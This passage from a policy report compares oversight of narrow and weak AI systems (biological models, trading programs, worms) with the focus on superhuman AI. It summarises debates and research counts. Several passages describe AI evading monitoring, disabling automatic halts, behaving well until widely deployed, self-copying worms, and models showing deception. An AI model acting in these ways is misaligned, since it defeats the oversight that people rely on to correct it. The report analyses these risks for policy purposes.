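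Other measures of training have similar weaknesses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan compared two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 after the first stage of training, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of abilities, below o3's 149. Kaplan therefore prefers to test what finished models can do, and also to check whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does.

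Voluntary guidance covers a wider range of systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a risk management framework for AI of any size. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) drafts additions on catastrophic risk and notes that AI other than multi-purpose models could also cause large-scale harm. It recommends that companies consider, for example, damage to a whole infrastructure sector. No law requires companies to follow such guidance, but courts and insurers may come to expect it, which would give the guidance some force.

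### Specialised biological models

Some narrow AI models are trained mainly on biological data and help scientists with research such as drug development. People might misuse some of these models to cause harm on a very large scale, so they are a good test of whether rules for large general-purpose models are enough.

One American rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, explicitly covered biological models. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, used about 10^24 operations, which is ten times the biological limit but a hundredth of the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

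The current laws contain no similar limit. SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a purely biological model of any size. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Anthropic's proposal lists biological weapons first among the risks, but it would place duties only on large developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its second part recommends measures that would make a biological attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates".

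The remaining safeguards are mostly voluntary. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who work on protein design pledged to assess the risks of their systems and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. But the research group Epoch AI reported in January 2025 that only 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguards.

This percentage is hard to interpret because many of the 375 are probably harmless and don't need safeguards. A more informative 2025 index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience covers 57 leading biological tools and places 13 in its highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so their developers can't withdraw them or control who uses them.

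Experts disagree about the danger mainly because an attacker would need more than a model's output. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that the tools then available had serious limits, partly because suitable data were scarce, and that physical production remained a separate obstacle. This is compatible with the index, which rates what a tool might contribute to misuse, not whether anyone could complete an attack. The National Academies reached their conclusion more than a year and a half ago, and the tools have improved since.

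People also disagree about who could use these tools. If the tools help only experts, few people could misuse them, though those few might do more harm than before. General-purpose models could widen this group by helping less skilled people operate specialised models. Known attacks are not enough to settle the question, and a fully realistic test would be dangerous.

Rules would also hinder some useful research, since the same models help researchers develop medicines and vaccines. A computation limit is a crude way to choose which models to restrict, because it could include harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. It would be better to assess what models can do and restrict access to only the few of most concern, but somebody would need the expertise and legal authority to identify them.

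### Who oversees each pathway

Most of the pathways have an overseer, but its powers usually predate machine learning systems. The table includes rules written for AI and rules that apply to any software, such as the circuit breakers that halt share trading.

| Pathway | Who oversees it | Main instruments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms and AI-run attacks | Police and cybersecurity agencies | Computer crime laws, company safeguards, frontier laws for the largest models | Small open-weight models fall below every computation threshold, and criminals ignore the rules |
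| Trading programs | Financial regulators, exchanges and central banks | Circuit breakers and limits on orders | Tests of how many AI agents behave together are only beginning, and currency markets have no central halt |
| Automated infrastructure | Regulators for each sector | Reliability standards, guidance on operational technology, the EU's high-risk rules | The guidance is voluntary, and the EU's rules start in December 2027 and exclude fixed programs |
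| Nuclear warning and military targeting | Governments and their armed forces | Laws of war, internal policies, promises to keep people in control | The AI Act exempts military systems, and the nuclear promises don't cover the information leaders receive |
| Specialised biological models | No single body | Voluntary pledges and suppliers' checks | No law described here sets a threshold for them |
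| Harms that accumulate | Nobody | Separate rules for each sector | SB 53 and the RAISE Act count only single incidents |

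## Whether safety work neglects these systems

Critics say that AI safety researchers study worms, trading programs and grid controllers too little, that warnings about superintelligence draw public attention away from such systems, and that the field's methods don't suit them. Any one of these complaints could be true without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### How the field defines itself

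Some of the alleged neglect comes from how AI safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares two definitions. Under the broader one, the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under the narrower one, the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.

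The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would endorse the broad view if asked but follow the narrow one in practice. This matters because a field's boundaries influence which projects get money and which experts governments consult. Researchers who experiment on present models also have to argue that their results will apply to future ones, and those who already hold the narrow view are the most willing to argue this.

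The narrow view limits safety work to catastrophes caused by future systems, which excludes most of the systems in this report. A blackout that killed thousands of people would be catastrophic, but the controller that caused it would not be a future system. Researchers in AI ethics study harm from present systems but seldom write about catastrophes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers from AI safety and AI ethics, and words for catastrophic risk appear only in the safety papers. Researchers in both fields can therefore overlook catastrophes caused by weak systems.

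Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field will prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent than if it excludes some projects from the start. This is nearly true by definition, and it assumes that researchers can rank projects well. A field with a narrow aim may build up expertise faster. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority by saying that work on these risks would still come first whenever it had the most merit, though they suspect that it often would not.

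Even the broad view covers only AI, so it leaves out fixed programs such as NotPetya.

### What researchers publish

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count. It covers 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on AI and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025, and classes 2,182 of them as safety research. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The table shows some of their topics.

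| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model arrives at its output) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Control, deception, dangerous abilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Safety of many AI systems acting together | 19 | 0.9% |

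These figures contradict the idea that safety researchers write mostly about AI takeover, at least at conferences. They do support the narrower complaint that safety research neglects deployed systems and the interactions between them. Only 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, and fewer than 1% were mainly about how several AI systems behave together. The failures described earlier, from the crash of May 2010 to the Virginia data centres, happened in deployed systems and often involved several of them.

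The count has limits. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts, and Silva's main question was whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities. Silva also defined safety as work on highly capable systems and put the robustness of narrow models in a separate class, so the total doesn't measure how much research there is on narrow AI. None of the ten conferences focuses on computer security, power engineering or finance, where much of the work on computer worms, blackouts and market crashes would appear.

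Other counts give different results because they define safety differently. A keyword search in *Brainrot* (2026) found over 2,000 safety papers at top AI conferences in 2025, about 12% of the total and nearly twice Silva's share. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are everyday problems for narrow systems, and only a few papers discussed existential risk.

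Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than its reputation suggests. Their method made this result likely, since they searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and left out most of the online forums where people discuss superintelligence. They ran the search in November 2023, so it also missed the field's recent growth. More importantly for weak systems, they excluded papers that applied to only one use of AI, which could have ruled out a study of AI in power grids even if it was useful to grid operators.

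*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closest to measuring work on AI in use. It reports that high-risk areas such as medicine accounted for 6% of academic papers on generative AI and 4% of corporate ones. It attributes these low shares to commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk. The counts fit that explanation but don't establish it, because companies may also publish little about their customers for legal reasons. All of these studies count papers rather than money, and one large grant can pay for more work than dozens of papers represent.

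Recent research on AI worms is the best counterexample to the claim that safety work neglects these systems. Palisade Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic all tested whether AI can copy itself, and GovAI published Halstead and Righetti's estimates of the damage from worms. All four organisations work on risks from advanced AI. But people also fear that superhuman systems will copy themselves, and this central concern gave the organisations a second reason to study worms. That reason does not apply to systems such as pump controllers, and the work on infrastructure and trading described earlier came mostly from regulators, central banks and engineers.

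### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction a global priority would leave less attention for surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) also puts more urgent harms first because research money is limited.

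Richards and colleagues wrote that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example through an automated nuclear strike system, and that "flawed, not-so-intelligent AI systems" were more likely to cause this than superintelligent ones. They accepted some research on extinction but objected to making it a top priority.

There is little evidence that concern about extinction crowds out other concerns among the public. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. The experiments can't show what happens in a legislature or a funding agency, where time and money are limited.

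California's and New York's rules on catastrophic risk cover only frontier models, which gives the complaint some support. But the EU regulated both frontier models and weaker systems, and nobody knows whether American lawmakers would have regulated weaker systems if they had never heard of superintelligence.

El Louadi (2025) makes a harsher version of the complaint in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calling existential risk an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. El Louadi says this diverts funding and helps large companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. The paper gives no figures for the diverted money. Its main spending figure, a rise in yearly AI research and development from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, is mostly money for building AI rather than studying its dangers.

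El Louadi's argument also relied on what AI had not yet done by November 2025, and part of it is already out of date. El Louadi saw no break in the steady rate at which models were getting better at predicting text. A year later the evaluator METR calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that OpenAI's prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. El Louadi also found no sign of strategic awareness. In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that one model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions in training would shape later models. Neither finding amounts to the runaway self-improvement that El Louadi doubts, but both weaken an argument that relies on such signs never having been observed.

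The 2023 essay holds up better because most of it is about priorities. One of its reassurances was that people supply AI with all its resources, but Guan and colleagues' test worm took its own computing power. The worm still depended on people for electricity and hardware.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more constructive criticism in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that any AI will be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They think the danger lies in a system's power, meaning its ability to change the world. Many alignment researchers assume that AI will become very powerful and try to give it good goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining that much power.

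In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of trying to make models refuse harmful requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud, because only the user knows the rest of the plan. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. By the same reasoning, checks on orders for dangerous materials protect against biological attacks with or without AI.

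Their general strategy is resilience, which includes preparing so that a shock does less harm. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. These measures would be useful whatever AI becomes. They also cautiously favour releasing open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Releasing open models has a drawback even if superintelligence never arrives, because computer worms can use them.

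Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning efforts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it leaves society dependent on a few models, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it wherever that model is used. Windows worms were so damaging because of the same problem, known as common-mode failure.

The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) uses computer worms as a precedent for resilience. It attributes the defeat of worms to better practices at software companies rather than restrictions on computers. The companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and distributed updates more reliably. Halstead and Righetti largely agree in their history, but these improvements took years and did not prevent WannaCry.

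Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the change was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They blame slow government, which has done little to fund resilience even where people with opposing views of AI agree on it. Narayanan had been more optimistic about society's preparedness for catastrophic risks in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, where he wrote, "We have work to do but we're on track."

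Their argument has two gaps that matter for weak systems. They explicitly leave out military AI, which includes the pathway with the largest possible death toll. They also argue that people are good at building narrow automatic tools for tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, while keeping overall control themselves. But the trading programs of May 2010 were also narrow tools, and they caused trouble by reacting to one another.

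One of their predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting world events. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat the best AI systems by 20 points per question in a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but a small further gain by AI would be enough to refute it.

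### The case for concentrating on superhuman systems

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. They agree that monitoring and similar controls work while AI is close to human level, and that these controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed at that level, but they don't expect it to.

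The forecasters compare the two situations to ordinary computer security and espionage. A company that filters its email can assume that the filter isn't secretly working for the attacker, but an intelligence agency can't assume this about its staff, so it puts great effort into checking their loyalty. They think a superhuman AI would pose a much harder version of the agency's problem. If its goals were wrong, it might prevent anyone from correcting them, and people could have no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

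A superhuman system might be able to prevent people from correcting it, which is a good reason to treat such systems as a special problem. Knight Capital's faulty server had no way to prevent engineers from unplugging it. But correcting a system does not necessarily undo the harm it has caused. Switching off a faulty nuclear warning computer, which engineers could have done at any time, would not have brought back a missile launched because of it. Copies of a worm can also keep running on machines whose owners don't know about the infection.

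Defenders of the present focus also point out that other professions already work on the safety of weak systems. Suppose progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, n, so that one more person adds about 1/n. If 10,000 people work on computer security and 100 on controlling superhuman AI, an extra person adds 100 times as much progress to the second problem as to the first. Computer security would have to matter 100 times as much for that person to do equal good there.

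The argument is sound if the existing professions cover the problem. They have covered part of it, with circuit breakers for share markets and reliability rules for power grids. Their work on AI itself is newer. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how firms keep their services running, describes current practice as less developed for a firm's dependence on AI than for the threat from AI-run attacks. BIS, for example, has not yet published results on how AI portfolio managers behave together. The number of people working on such questions may be closer to 100 than to 10,000.

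The size of the stakes is another reason. Suppose weak systems have a 20% chance of causing a disaster this century that kills a million people, or 200,000 expected deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one in 40,000 chance of superhuman AI causing it would produce the same expected deaths. If people not yet born are also counted, an even smaller chance would be enough.

This calculation compares the size of the two problems, not how much good a project would do. Halving the risk from weak systems would save 100,000 lives on average. If superhuman AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction, a project that cut the chance to 0.999% would save 80,000 on average. The size of the larger risk therefore doesn't settle which one to work on unless researchers also have some idea of how to reduce it.

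### Which methods serve both aims

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its training methods don't work on a fixed program, which has nothing to train. But alignment researchers also study goals that leave out something important, and that idea applies to fixed programs such as the selling program of May 2010, whose goal left out price.

Narayanan and Kapoor list control methods from older branches of engineering, including monitoring, automatic halts and giving each program only the access it needs. The table compares some of these with methods from AI safety research.

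| Method | Fixed programs | Weak AI models | Superhuman systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Works well | Works well | Helps unless the system finds a way round the limits |
| Monitoring with an automatic halt | Works if the halt is independent and fast enough | The same | The system might hide what it is doing or disable the halt |
| Staged release | Reveals faults before they reach everyone | The same | The system might behave well until it is widely used |
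| Backups and practice at manual operation | Speed up recovery | The same | Help only if people can regain control |
| Interpretability | Unnecessary, since engineers can read the code | Can reveal faulty reasoning | Might reveal hidden goals |
| Alignment training | Does not apply | Deters casual misuse, but users can undo it in open-weight models | Essential if people can't keep control by other means |

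The first four methods would help with every kind of system, so research on them is useful even if superhuman AI never arrives. They are weaker against a system that tries to defeat them, which is why people who expect such systems don't want to rely on them alone.

Resilience also serves both aims. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls it a "foundational, albeit overlooked" way to reduce existential risk. Stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down networks or power supplies, which would itself be dangerous. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its network would cope better with a worm, or with a shutdown the government ordered to contain an AI.

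Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI still accept many of their policy conclusions. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* suggests these conclusions may be correct because AI is abnormal, since defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up.

Other safety methods apply poorly to these systems. Tests for dangerous abilities don't cover the job a customer will give a model, and tests of one model at a time provide little evidence of what 10,000 copies would do together. Safety researchers would need access to deployed systems to study these problems, and the companies that run those systems have few reasons to grant it.

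### Where the two sides part

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project's forecasters about how long failures will remain correctable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved itself in minor ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws, and its owners shut it down long before anyone would put it in charge of a factory. The forecasters think that adoption depends on the least cautious users, and that an AI that understood the test could pass it and behave differently later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem.

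Adoption so far supports both sides. In the Bank of England's survey, only 2% of financial firms gave AI agents broad autonomy, which fits the expectation that adopters will be cautious. But US forces used Maven to help choose targets very quickly in the war on Iran, which is evidence against that expectation.

The two sides also differ on whether institutions can keep pace. Britain's central bank, financial regulator and finance ministry warned in May 2026 that frontier models could already outperform skilled people at cyberattacks. *The AI Resilience Gap* points out that the three bodies asked firms to strengthen their defences but introduced no new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. If delays of these lengths are typical, attackers will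 often have a new ability before a rule covers it, which weakens the case for leaving weak systems to existing institutions.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is how to weigh likely, moderate losses against less certain, extreme ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, which is clearly possible, and think estimates of AI risk are too poorly founded to guide policy. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war are uncertain too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The project argues that deep uncertainty doesn't justify treating the danger as zero.

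The same standard creates a problem for critics who want more work on weak systems. Estimates of moderate losses can draw on a long record of worms, crashes and blackouts. But no automated system has caused a global catastrophe, so any estimate of that risk depends on judgement, much as estimates for superhuman AI do.
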